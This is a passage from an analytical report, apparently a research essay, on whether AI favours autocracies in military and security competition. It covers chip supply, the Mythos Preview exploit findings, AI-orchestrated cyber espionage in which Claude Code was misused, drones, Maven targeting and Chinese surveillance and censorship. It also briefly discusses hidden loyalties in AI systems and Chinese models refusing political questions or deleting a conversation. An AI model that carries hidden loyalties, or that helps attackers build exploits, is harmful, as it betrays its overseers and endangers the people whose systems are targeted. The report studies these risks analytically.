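The third row comes from Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. The last row comes from *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), which maps more than a thousand Chinese sites. It notes that published estimates of China's capacity differ by a factor of 15, so nobody should rely too heavily on a single figure.

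Smuggled and rented chips partly explain how a country with perhaps a seventh of the compute is only a few months behind in models. If all the money in the Supermicro case had been spent on Nvidia's B300 chips, at about $40,000 each, it would have bought roughly 60,000, with nearly twice the compute of Horinger. That is an upper limit because servers contain other parts. Copying and inflated test scores probably explain more of the narrow gap.

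Matching a rival's AI model is also easier than matching the number of copies it can run. If two states have identical AI but one has seven times as many chips, that state is stronger because it can run seven times as many copies. Amodei's country of 50 million geniuses would face a country of about 7 million. Stealing the model would not close this gap, so a shortage of compute may matter more once AI does most of the work than it does while companies compete over benchmark scores.

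### What would have to change for China to lead

Democracies hold the lead in all these figures. The figures are evidence about whether leads last, but they also count against the first of the five steps, that an authoritarian state gets ahead.

American policy could change that fastest. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that if the United States sold China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so the sale would provide more than three times the computing power of Huawei's output for the year.

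China could also solve the problem itself, though probably not soon. Huawei plans to stack layers of circuits to make up for its less advanced factories, but Epoch AI doesn't expect Huawei's first AI chip of this kind until 2030, two years after Nvidia's. In an optimistic case for Chinese memory production, Huawei would make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100 chips in 2030, still less than a fifth of what Epoch expects from Nvidia in 2028.

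If chips stopped being the scarcest input, electricity might become the scarcest, and China is stronger in electricity. Yew and Wen (2026) report in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* that China's huge power station programme could help it narrow the gap. A war over Taiwan, where TSMC makes the main parts of Nvidia's chips, could cut off new supplies to American companies, although they would keep the chips they had. A new method that needed far less compute would help China more than the United States, unless American companies could also use it and run it on more chips.

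The claim of a lasting authoritarian advantage contains some tension, because it assumes that China can close the American lead but that nobody could then close China's. Both can be true if leads begin to compound only late, for example when AI takes over research completely, and China happens to be ahead at that moment. If leads already compound, the American lead should be growing, and if they never do, a Chinese lead would be as fragile as the American one. A lasting Chinese advantage is therefore possible, but under narrower conditions than the idea that whoever leads will win implies.

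### From better models to a stronger state

A country can also have the best AI without getting the most out of it. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding studied how earlier industrial revolutions changed the balance of power. He argues that a country rises by spreading a general-purpose technology, one with uses almost everywhere, through its whole economy, rather than by dominating the newest industry, as many people assume. In the late nineteenth century Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States became the leading economic power, which Ding attributes to its wide use of machine tools and its large supply of ordinary engineers. In the 1980s Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips, but it did not overtake the United States, where computers spread through more of the economy.

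On this view, a lead of a few months in models matters much less than differences in adoption that last for decades. It is unclear which country is ahead in adoption. Ding has argued that China is weaker at spreading technology than at inventing it. Recorded Future (2025), a security company, also expects diffusion to decide who benefits from AI, but cites patents as one sign that China leads in many industries. A patent shows that somebody had an idea for using AI, but not that any factory has adopted it.

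Armed forces have the same problem. Michael Horowitz, another political scientist, argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much it costs and how much an armed force has to reorganise to use it. Britain's navy had the first aircraft carrier with a full-length flat deck, in 1918, but mostly used carriers to support its battleships. The American and Japanese navies did more to turn them into a main striking force. AI software is cheap to copy, so by Horowitz's reasoning many states will be able to get it, and the advantage will go to those that can reorganise around it.

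The national security leaders whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed for OpenAI often called adoption the decisive factor. One thought officials already had enough information about AI but lacked a "visceral belief" in it. Jack Shanahan, a retired American general, described decision-makers torn between people who say AI will end the human race and people who say it can't add four-digit numbers. These are opinions from a sample that OpenAI chose, but the people who hold them know from trying how long it takes to change large military organisations.

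Slow adoption can cancel a lead in AI. Suppose one state's models are six months ahead of its rival's, but it takes three years to put a new model into military service and the rival takes two. The first state's forces are then using the best AI of three years ago, while the rival's are using AI equal to the best of two and a half years ago. The rival's forces therefore have better AI, even though its laboratories are behind.

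Powerful AI might shorten these delays. Pruet and colleagues recall that factory owners first used electricity simply to replace a central source of mechanical power, and only later found better uses for it. An AI that could redesign the factory, rewrite the manuals and train the staff might compress this learning into a few years. But it could not speed up construction without robots, and it could not make generals trust it. The delay is shortest for work done entirely on computers, so a lead in models should turn into usable force first in cyber operations.

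## What AI in cyber operations and in recent wars shows about attack and defence

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at breaking into software that the company decided not to sell it to the public. At first, only selected defenders could use it. This restricted release is the closest thing so far to a test of how much a few months' lead in cyber operations matters.

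### A model for defenders first

To break into a computer, an attacker has to find a flaw in its software and then build an exploit, a working method of using the flaw. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Mythos Preview did both in every major operating system and web browser when its testers told it to. The testers also gave it known flaws in Firefox, and it built working exploits from them 181 times. An older Anthropic model had done so twice in several hundred attempts. Engineers with no training in security asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and had one the next morning.

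The model's hacking skill came from general improvements in coding and reasoning; Anthropic had not trained it specifically to hack. The same improvements made it better at repairing software, so a government would find it hard to build an AI that was excellent at defence but useless for attack.

Mythos Preview's lead was clearer in building exploits than in finding flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit building, and put the model about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. Organisations that used it reported a far larger number of serious flaws than in 2025, but they were also spending much more to find them, and older models might have found many of the same ones.

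Anthropic gave defenders access through *Project Glasswing* and offered up to $100 million of free use. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations received access. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more. Anthropic said it restricted access because nobody had safeguards strong enough to stop criminals from misusing such a model.

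### Hundreds of repairs, and a long queue

Firefox provides the clearest count of what defenders gained from AI. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) shows that Firefox's developers fixed 20 to 30 security bugs in a typical month of 2025 and 423 in April 2026. Mythos Preview found roughly 300 of the 423, made up of 271 for the Firefox 150 release and about a third of another 111. Other models, outside researchers and older methods found the rest.

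Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs as high severity, meaning that normal use, such as visiting a web page, could trigger them. One such bug is usually not enough to take over a computer, because Firefox runs each website's code in a walled-off process that an attacker must also escape.

Researchers had previously found several ways out of the walled-off process that all relied on the same weakness. Mozilla changed the design to remove that weakness instead of fixing each escape separately. Mythos Preview tried that route many times and failed. When defenders remove a whole class of flaws, they don't have to find each one before attackers do.

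Curl, a program that transfers data over the internet, had far fewer flaws left to find. It is among the most heavily checked programs in the world, and its maintainers had already used several AI tools on it. Mythos Preview reported five problems, but only one proved to be a real vulnerability, and it was minor.

Firefox and curl help show where today's software stands in Garfinkel and Dafoe's scaling argument, in which more searching by both sides helps attackers first and defenders later. In April, Firefox seemed to be at the stage that favours attackers, with hundreds of serious flaws available to whoever searched first, and Mozilla does not think it has found them all. Curl seemed close to the stage that favours defenders, at least against this model. But an attacker who wants to get into a country's networks can target programs that nobody has checked as carefully.

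Many of those programs are open source, so anyone can read and reuse the code, and volunteers often maintain them. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of such programs, who had patched 75, according to its update on *Project Glasswing* (2026). Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up. Companies repairing their own code went faster, using another Anthropic model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

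The backlog was still long in the programme's fifth month. For *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck checked Anthropic's public ledger. Anthropic counted 26,153 findings, of which about 2,500 had reached maintainers, and the ledger listed 202 as fixed. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patches, and Garrity could not reconcile the two figures. The model also overestimated the flaws' severity. Among flaws rated by both the model and the maintainers, the model rated 92% high or critical, compared with only 51% for the maintainers.

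Bruce Schneier, a security expert, also complains in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic asks for trust instead of releasing details. He denies that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models do. Even if Anthropic's count of flaws is right, it is a poor measure of how much safer anyone is, because a flaw remains open until somebody repairs it. A spy who stole the list of flaws could use it to choose targets.

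### The time between a flaw and its repair

A software patch protects users only once they install it, and publishing it shows attackers where the flaw was. Carlini and colleagues found that Mythos Preview could work backwards from a published patch to an exploit without human help, a task that used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks. Users therefore need to install each patch before attackers exploit the flaw it fixes.

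Three sets of figures show how that race was going. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) summarises the telecoms company Verizon's annual study of breaches, which covers 13,000 organisations. Kutscher's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) and Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* give figures from Mandiant, Google's security consultancy. The most recent figures come from Garrity's *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (2026).

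| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Median time an organisation takes to patch a flaw fully (Verizon) | 32 days in the 2025 report | 43 days in the 2026 report |
| Share of flaws known to be in use by attackers that organisations had fully fixed (Verizon) | 38% in the 2025 report | 26% in the 2026 report |
| Average time from a patch to the first attack (Google) | 63 days in 2018 | 7 days before the patch in 2025 |
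| Median time from a flaw's publication to its known use by attackers (Garrity) | 120 days in 2025 | 80 days in early 2026 |
| Share of attacked flaws that attackers used by the day of publication (Garrity) | 29% in 2025 | 23% in early 2026 |

The first four rows favour attackers, but AI is not the main reason. Verizon's data end in October 2025, months before Mythos Preview. Verizon attributes the slower patching to the growing number of flaws, and Mandiant still attributed the vast majority of break-ins in 2025 to ordinary human and technical failures. The minus-seven-day figure is an average, so a few flaws that attackers used long before anyone patched them could pull it down.

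Garrity's figures for 2026 are the best evidence on whether AI has made things worse since then. The number of newly published flaws rose 45% from the previous half-year, while the number that attackers were newly known to use rose only 10%. Attackers had used 14 of the 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI, or 1.3%, which is about the same share as for flaws in general. Garrity concludes that AI's effect has been "real but modest" and that better models currently help defenders more than attackers.

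That conclusion is reasonable for crime, but the figures are much weaker evidence about war. Attacks often come to light months later. A government that found a flaw in a rival's power grid and saved it for a war would not appear in any of these counts.

### Break-ins with AI

One state had already used AI on a large scale before Mythos Preview existed. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how, in September 2025, the company detected hackers using its coding tool, Claude Code, to attack about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic concluded with high confidence that the Chinese state was sponsoring the hackers. The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025) reports that some of the break-ins succeeded and that Anthropic then banned the accounts.

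These hackers used an American model, so they did not need China to lead in AI. A state that is behind can use the leader's AI like this until the leader notices. Anthropic could see what the hackers were doing because the model ran on computers it controlled, which would not have been the case if they had downloaded a model and run it themselves.

Reports of AI-assisted attacks became more frequent during 2026:

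- In September, The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) described a criminal who used a team of AI agents to steal login details.
- In November, Google reported that Russian-speaking hackers had run the first fully automated AI cyberattack, according to Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*.
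- Google also described an AI-assisted break-in in the American aerospace sector and the use of AI by Chinese and North Korean hackers, as DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says*.
- Switzerland confirmed its first five attacks with AI agents. Four succeeded, two of them against critical infrastructure, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026).
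- In December, Microsoft described an attack on an internet provider in which the intruder planted hidden access on three servers within 13 minutes. The case appears in The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026).

The Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches* relays a more alarming report that suspected Chinese hackers used an AI tool to get into classified American systems. If true, this would be the most important case, but a second-hand news report is weak evidence.

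Attackers gained in most of these cases, but the cases cannot be used to estimate how often such attacks work, because failed attacks are less likely to make the news and perfectly hidden ones never do. The four successes out of five in Switzerland therefore do not measure the overall success rate.

Attackers and defenders probably had access to similar AI. By June only about 200 organisations could use Mythos Preview, so most potential victims had to rely on models that anyone, including attackers, could buy or download. But a criminal can try many organisations and needs only one that has been careless, while every organisation has to protect itself all the time.

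Today's AI also seems better suited to theft than to preparing for war. Google found that automated tools gave up stealth for speed and left obvious traces. In the espionage cases that Mandiant investigated in 2025, intruders typically went unnoticed for 122 days. A state that planned to shut down a rival's command network at the start of a war would have to stay hidden for at least that long, and the traces left by AI tools might expose the plan.

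Military networks should also be harder to break into than most of the networks in these reports. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the long simulated attacks that Britain's AI Security Institute uses as tests. But the researchers quoted in Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* could not say whether the model could break into well-defended systems.

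### What a few months of exclusive access are worth

Anthropic gave defenders a head start of about seven months at most. In November, anyone could download the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro. In British tests, it performed about as well as the successor to Mythos Preview, which was slightly stronger than Mythos Preview itself.

A seven-month lead in AI can give defenders enough time to protect many of the people who use their software. Suppose a software company takes 30 days to find its flaws and 14 to write the repairs, and half of its customers install them within another 43, so that half are safe after 87 days. Attackers who get an equally good model after seven months are about four months too late to exploit the flaws against those customers, while attackers who get it after two months can strike before half of the customers have installed the repairs. Customers who never install the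 repairs gain nothing in either case.

A hostile government with the same head start could do a great deal of damage. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, Beijing would have been able to use it first and could have broken further into American infrastructure. The Americans would not have known about most of the flaws the model found, so they would have had no patches to install for them.

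A government that used a lead in AI to break into a rival's networks could keep that access after the lead ended. Kutscher describes a spying program called BRICKSTORM that remained in some networks for nearly 400 days and routinely survived attempts to remove it. A government with a seven-month lead could install similar programs and still be inside its rival's networks a year later, when the rival had equally good AI.

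Its gains would be limited, because each use of a secret flaw risks revealing it, and the rival's AI could later help find the intruders. American defenders would also have had fairly good AI. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released around the same time as Mythos Preview, two or three months ahead of the trend, and so only four or five months behind Mythos Preview.

Giving a model to defenders first does not necessarily reassure a rival. Anthropic quotes a Chinese security analyst who compared Mythos Preview to a Gatling gun and wrote that China was "still sharpening our swords". Chinese officials cannot check whether American intelligence agencies are using the model for attack, and all the launch partners Anthropic named were American. But Chinese companies use Linux and other open-source programs, so some of the repairs protect China too.

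### Drones on both sides in Ukraine

Russia and Ukraine use similar drones and quickly copy each other's improvements. The most common type on the front line is a small, cheap aircraft with a camera and an explosive, which a pilot steers into its target. In March 2025 Roman Kostenko, the secretary of the Ukrainian parliament's defence committee, told the *New York Times* that drones caused about 70% of casualties on both sides.

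Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a British defence institute, gave a similar figure for equipment in *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo-Ukrainian War* (2025), attributing 60% to 70% of damaged and destroyed Russian systems to drones. Drones did this damage even though 60% to 80% of Ukraine's small attack drones never reached their targets. They are cheap enough that an army can afford to lose most of them.

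Attackers have moved very slowly in this war. In *Russia's Grinding War in Ukraine* (2026), Seth Jones and Riley McCabe of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American research institute, found that Russia's main offensives since early 2024 had advanced at average rates of 15 to 70 metres a day. At those rates, an army would need roughly two to nine years to cover 50 kilometres.

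This fits Fearon's guess that better sensors and aim would help defenders on land. Drones can easily see and hit troops and vehicles that gather for an attack, while soldiers in a trench are at least partly hidden. But drones are not the only explanation, since Ukraine's own offensive in 2023 stalled in deep minefields before small drones did most of the killing. Stephen Biddle, who made a similar point about the Gulf War, argued that year in *Back in the Trenches* that well-prepared defences had been stopping attackers for a century. Drones also help Russia attack, by destroying the vehicles that supply Ukrainian troops. The war is good evidence that defence can remain strong when both sides have many drones, but weaker evidence that the drones are the reason.

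Defence against long-range drones works differently. On the night of 7 September 2025, Russia launched more than 800 drones and decoys at Ukraine. The Ukrainian air force reported stopping 747, more than nine in ten, which left about 60. If Russia had sent 80 and Ukraine had stopped the same share, about six would have been left. Garfinkel and Dafoe's example of missiles fired at a warship follows the same pattern.

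AI plays a small but growing part in this. Jamming often cuts the link between a drone and its pilot shortly before impact, so some drones now use AI to steer themselves over the last stretch. Kateryna Bondar, also of CSIS, reported in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) that self-steering raises the share of drones that hit from 10–20% to 70–80%. A pilot who needed five to ten drones per hit would then need one or two. Self-steering helps both attackers and defenders. It probably helps defenders more during an assault, when the attackers are in the open, but attackers can use the same drones beforehand to destroy the defenders' guns.

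### Maven and the war on Iran

When the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, the United States had much better technology than Iran. American forces used Maven, a Palantir system that combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence and helps officers choose targets. *Newsweek*'s *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

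*Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), an earlier study by Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University, describes an American army unit that used Maven in exercises. With about 20 people, the unit handled targets about as well as a staff of more than 2,000 had done in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. By this account, AI let a small staff do work that had previously required a very large one. The software did not provide the aircraft, the missiles or the ability to fly over the enemy's territory.

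One of the strikes hit a school in the town of Minab and killed about 120 children. American officials quoted in the press blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, *Outlook India* reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. In June, according to *The Next Web*, Amodei said that a human makes the final decision on a strike and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in this one.

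These explanations are compatible. If the record of a building is years out of date, faster software sends the mistake to a pilot sooner and leaves people less time to catch it. Nobody has published how many people checked the 1,000 targets or how long they took. If 20 people had checked them all in 24 hours without sleeping, each target would have received less than half an hour of one person's attention.

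The strike on the school, which relied on outdated intelligence, killed Iranian children but did not harm the attacker. In an attempt to disarm a nuclear state, the same kind of mistake about a missile launcher could leave that state able to destroy one of the attacker's own cities.

### Why the two wars moved at different speeds

Movement was very slow in Ukraine, where both sides had similar technology, while strikes were very rapid in Iran, where the two sides' technology was unequal. Fearon would expect this pattern, as would Amodei, who thinks a defender needs AI comparable to the attacker's.

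But Russia is trying to take and hold land, while the figure for Iran counts targets hit from a distance. Russia can also hit distant targets quickly, as it did with those 800 drones in one night, while its soldiers advance a few dozen metres a day. Since the pace differs this much within a war between the same two countries, much of the contrast with Iran probably comes from the type of operation rather than the balance of technology.

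The wars in Ukraine and Iran also differed in ways other than their use of AI. Russia never won control of the air over Ukraine, and Ukraine's allies supplied it with weapons and intelligence. The United States already had far better aircraft and satellites than Iran before it had Maven, so it would have had a large advantage without any AI. As with the Gulf War, we cannot tell from the result how much the newest technology added. Even with a thousand strikes in a day, the United States would have needed an army to enter Iran and stay there to conquer it.

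Neither Ukraine nor Iran had nuclear weapons, so these wars cannot show whether AI would help a state to overcome a nuclear deterrent. They also did not involve what Amodei calls powerful AI, which could work for weeks without supervision at 10 to 100 times human speed. AI steered drones over their last few hundred metres and sorted intelligence for officers, but people planned the campaigns.

Amodei acknowledges that even powerful AI may have to wait for physical processes. Even if an AI planned an assault in seconds, vehicles would still have to cross the minefield, and someone would have to build the drones that protected them. The wars are better evidence about those delays than about what powerful AI might invent to get around them.

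## Studies of whether AI suits autocracies better than democracies

Most of the evidence on chips, submarines and drones applies to any government. Regime type could still matter if autocracies found more uses for AI than democracies did, developed it faster, or made worse decisions with it. Researchers have looked for all three effects, mostly in China and with AI far weaker than the systems assumed in claims of a lasting advantage.

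### Facial recognition and unrest in China

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues tested whether facial recognition helps the Chinese government keep control, and whether police spending on it helps the companies that make it. They compared news records of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with a database of about 3 million government contracts. In 28,023 of those contracts, the police or another public security agency bought from a facial-recognition company.

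Local police in China bought more facial recognition in the three months after unrest. Some other local change might have caused both the unrest and the purchases, so Beraja and colleagues used the weather as a check. When there are protests elsewhere in China, local weather, such as thunder or rain, affects whether one also breaks out in a given area, but it gives the police there no other obvious reason to buy software. Police also bought more facial recognition after unrest that the weather helped to explain.

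It was harder to establish whether the purchases reduced unrest, because the places with the most unrest buy the most AI. Beraja and colleagues therefore measured how much unrest rose in each prefecture, usually a city and its surroundings, when the weather was of a kind that tends to bring unrest. Where the police had more AI by one standard deviation, a common measure of how much places differ, the rise was about a quarter smaller. The margin of error is wide, from almost no reduction to about half. AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies had no clear effect, which suggests that the police systems made the difference, rather than a local government's general enthusiasm for technology.

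The suppliers also benefited. A company that won its first police contract after a period of unrest released about ten extra software products within two years, a rise of 49%. Some of these were for shops and other private customers. The companies also became more likely to export. One probable reason is that the contracts gave them surveillance video to train their software on. Chinese companies held the top four places in an American government ranking of facial-recognition accuracy.

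The findings of Beraja and colleagues support the first of the five steps, that an authoritarian state takes the lead, but only for facial recognition. A police state has an unusual amount of the data that facial recognition needs. It has no such advantage in the advanced chips that large language models need, and China is behind in those. Beraja and colleagues also could not tell whether the police contracts held back other kinds of AI, and most of the new products they counted were small improvements. Because they studied only China, they cannot show that autocracy helps AI more than democracy does. They mention American military research, which led to the internet, as a case of a democracy and a new technology strengthening each other.

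They do not claim that AI is the main source of China's stability. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, cite the China Dissent Monitor, which has recorded a continuing rise in public dissent. The two findings are compatible because surveillance may prevent some protests while unpaid wages and land seizures cause others.

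### Sales to other governments

China also sells this technology abroad. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) found 1,636 international deals for surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021, of which China made 250 and the United States 215. American sales went mainly to mature democracies, while China's were almost evenly split between mature democracies and other countries. Compared with China's trade in other advanced technologies, its surveillance AI deals were about 22 percentage points more likely if the buyer was an autocracy or a weak democracy, a pattern not found in American sales.

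Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI in years of unrest, but mature democracies were not. According to a paper abstract reprinted by MindBlog (2025), the technology might favour rulers because they hold large administrative databases, which civil society groups usually lack.

Elections tended to become less fair in the autocracies and weak democracies that bought Chinese systems during unrest. Beraja and colleagues do not conclude that the technology caused the decline, because a government that wants more control may both buy cameras and rig elections. Purchases from the United States were associated with a decline of about the same size, although that estimate is less certain.

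One of the 21 undemocratic or weakly democratic countries that bought the most Chinese AI during unrest later became a full democracy, compared with five of the 23 that bought the least. If the purchases made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about 11% of the time. The result is suggestive, but it is weak evidence because only six countries became full democracies.

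Carrozza and colleagues think AI may do more for governments that are becoming authoritarian than for those that already are. China built its surveillance system over decades, with neighbourhood committees and local police stations as well as cameras. A weaker government can now buy much of the digital part as a package. But even if this produced more autocracies, they would not necessarily help China dominate other countries. China and the Soviet Union were both Communist dictatorships when their troops fought on their border in 1969.

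### Rulers who punish bad news

A government that frightens its people may have trouble finding out what they think. Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) argue in *Spirals of Delusion* that AI could make this problem worse. Elected governments learn of their mistakes, though imperfectly, from voters, newspapers and opposition parties, whereas in an autocracy citizens keep quiet and officials report success. When a new disease appeared in Wuhan in late 2019, local authorities punished a doctor who had warned of it and went on reporting no new cases. An AI trained on those reports would have rated the city healthy, and its answer might have seemed more objective than an official's. Leaders who acted on such answers would then create more records that fitted their beliefs.

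The political scientist Eddie Yang tested one part of this argument by running 10 million posts from the Chinese social network Weibo through a model that a Chinese company used to detect politically sensitive material, according to Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (2023). The abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), reports that AI censorship became less accurate as earlier censorship and repression increased. Accuracy fell most in crises, when people revealed what they really thought, and more data did not easily solve the problem. When people censor themselves, a model has few examples of the posts it is supposed to catch.

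Yang's experiment is good evidence about censorship software, but weaker evidence for the broader claim that AI will mislead rulers, because it did not examine any ruler's decisions.

Censorship also affects the language models that Chinese companies sell. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked models from China and elsewhere 145 political questions. The Chinese models refused to answer 30% to 60% of the time and the Western ones at most 3%, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*. The gap was smaller for less sensitive questions.

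Pan thinks Chinese models do very well on most tasks, which have nothing to do with politics. In an interview with Truex in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, she described a minor exception. She had asked the Chinese model DeepSeek for help with a family visit to the Great Wall, and it deleted the whole conversation when Mao Zedong came up.

An AI model that is censored on political topics such as Mao can still design a missile, but censorship would do more harm to a model used as an adviser, like Amodei's "virtual Bismarck". If the Chinese government asked such an adviser whether the Taiwanese would resist an invasion, an answer based on state media could be disastrous. The government could keep an uncensored model for its own use, but this would help only if officials were willing to show its answers to their leader.

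Democracies are not completely protected from this. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, reports that two American models, GPT-4o and Claude Opus, gave answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English. Waight (2026) explains that a state can influence models it does not regulate because its media become part of their training data. An American analyst who asked such a model about China in Chinese could pick up some of Beijing's errors.

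### False alarms and better AI

Police who use AI to predict who will cause trouble also face the problem of false alarms. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) gives the example of a system that is 99% accurate and scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats to the regime. The system will probably catch all ten, but it will also flag about 10,000 innocent people. If the police act on every alarm, they will make enemies of people who had been loyal, but if they make the system less sensitive, they will miss more of the real opponents.

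Anastasopoulos and Lian overstate their case when they say that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic. A system that wrongly flagged only one innocent person in 100,000 would produce about ten false alarms along with the ten real threats. A second check that was also 99% accurate, and made independent mistakes, would cut the original 10,000 false alarms to 100. Thousands of copies of a capable AI might also be able to study all 10,000 flagged people closely, which human police could not do.

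Their other objections would be harder to overcome with better AI. People change how they behave once they know what the system is designed to detect. Some future protesters have not yet decided to protest, so the system may have nothing to detect. Officials can also misuse the system. In 2022, people in Henan province who had lost access to their bank savings planned to protest, and local officials reportedly turned their COVID health codes red to stop them travelling.

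A government that has identified its opponents still has to stop them. In Iran, AI cameras helped the authorities look for women who broke the dress code but did not prevent a huge uprising in January 2026. The regime survived by shooting protesters and may have killed more than 30,000 people. In *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, Lian (2026) argues that autocrats still depend on enforcers who may disobey, although they would depend on them less if they had the automated forces that Amodei and Aschenbrenner expect.

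Powerful AI might also give rulers better information. It could check an official's harvest figures against satellite images, or reported factory output against electricity use. Molly Roberts, who studies Chinese censorship, told Truex that machines could reduce a government's dependence on human informants who have their own interests. She also expects activists to use AI against the government, so she thinks the overall effect is unclear.

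AI would help a ruler make better decisions only if he wanted the truth. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* presents a model in which repression and bad decisions reinforce each other. Repression makes losing power more dangerous for a dictator, who then chooses subordinates for loyalty over competence and so makes more mistakes. An obedient AI could be both loyal and competent, so the dictator would not have to choose between the two. But its engineers might fear him as much as his ministers do, and train it to tell him what he wants to hear.

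### Armies organised to prevent coups

The same choice between loyalty and competence weakens many armies. In *The Dictator's Army*, Talmadge (2015) examines how authoritarian armies promote officers, train troops, organise command and share information to find out why some fight well and others badly. A ruler who fears a coup may promote loyal officers over able ones, forbid large exercises, insist on approving every movement and stop commanders from talking to one another. These measures hinder coups, but they also make it harder for the army to fight a war.

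Talmadge compares North Vietnam with South Vietnam, and Iraq with Iran. Neither Vietnam was a democracy, but the North's leaders had much less reason to fear their generals, and their army generally fought better. Iraqi forces improved late in the war with Iran, after Saddam Hussein loosened some of the controls on them. The military weakness therefore comes from fear of a coup, and an autocracy without that fear can have a very good army. One-party rule alone is not a reason to expect China to fight badly.

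Guarding against coups can also make civil war more likely. Powell (2017) found that, among authoritarian regimes from 1971 to 2011, those that had done most to prevent coups were considerably more likely to face civil war, but only when the risk of a coup was high. Powell argues that such rulers let the regular army decay and depend on well-armed guard units, which they hesitate to send away from the capital when they feel threatened.

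Automated forces could remove much of this handicap. Drones have no political ambitions, so a ruler could safely give them the best software available. They could practise together in simulations, without giving officers a chance to meet and plot. A ruler with enough drones could also send some to fight rebels and keep others to guard the palace.

But a dictator worried about the secret loyalties that Forethought describes might buy drones from rival suppliers, stop their systems from sharing data and require personal approval for each attack. Those precautions would resemble the old ones and could do more damage. A drone that needs permission to attack is useless when the enemy jams its radio link, and an AI that has data on only part of the battlefield loses one of its main advantages over a human commander.

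Automation helps a dictator's army most if the dictator can check what the AI will do. Better methods for detecting hidden loyalties in AI systems would make coups less likely in democracies, but they would also let autocrats trust their own weapons. No good evidence yet shows whether autocracies or democracies would benefit more, because no army has replaced its officers with AI.

### What democracies gain and what they give up

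Autocracies have often struggled to innovate because inventors fear that the state will take what they build. Beraja and colleagues mention Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, whom the Chinese authorities detained for months after he angered the Party. They also give examples of autocracies that led the world in fields useful to the regime. The Soviet Union did so in aerospace and Germany in chemistry before the First World War, but neither country gained lasting dominance from its lead.

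In the United States, several private companies fund their own research and compete for scientists from around the world. The country also depends on allies for chips and chipmaking machines, which gives the alliance a strength that China has not been able to copy. But private companies can refuse a government's business. Of the 23 American companies in the export study, IBM, Microsoft and Google had announced bans on some surveillance sales, whether to certain regimes, police departments or governments in general.

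Courts also set limits. In 2019 the Moscow metro's cameras identified Nikolay Glukhin, an activist who had protested alone, and in 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russia had violated his privacy. Russia had already stopped recognising the court, so in practice the ruling restricts the democracies that still obey the court. Yet such limits do little to weaken a democracy against foreign powers, because it can build better interceptors or repair its software without tracking its own citizens' faces.

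Slow mobilisation might be a more serious disadvantage for democracies. A dictator can order companies to share their chips or make car factories produce drones, while an elected government may have to pass laws and defend them in court. But acting quickly helps only if the plan is good or the government quickly notices that it isn't. China was able to impose strict COVID lockdowns across a vast country, but it kept them for nearly three years, then suddenly abandoned most of them in December 2022 after protests and growing economic strain.

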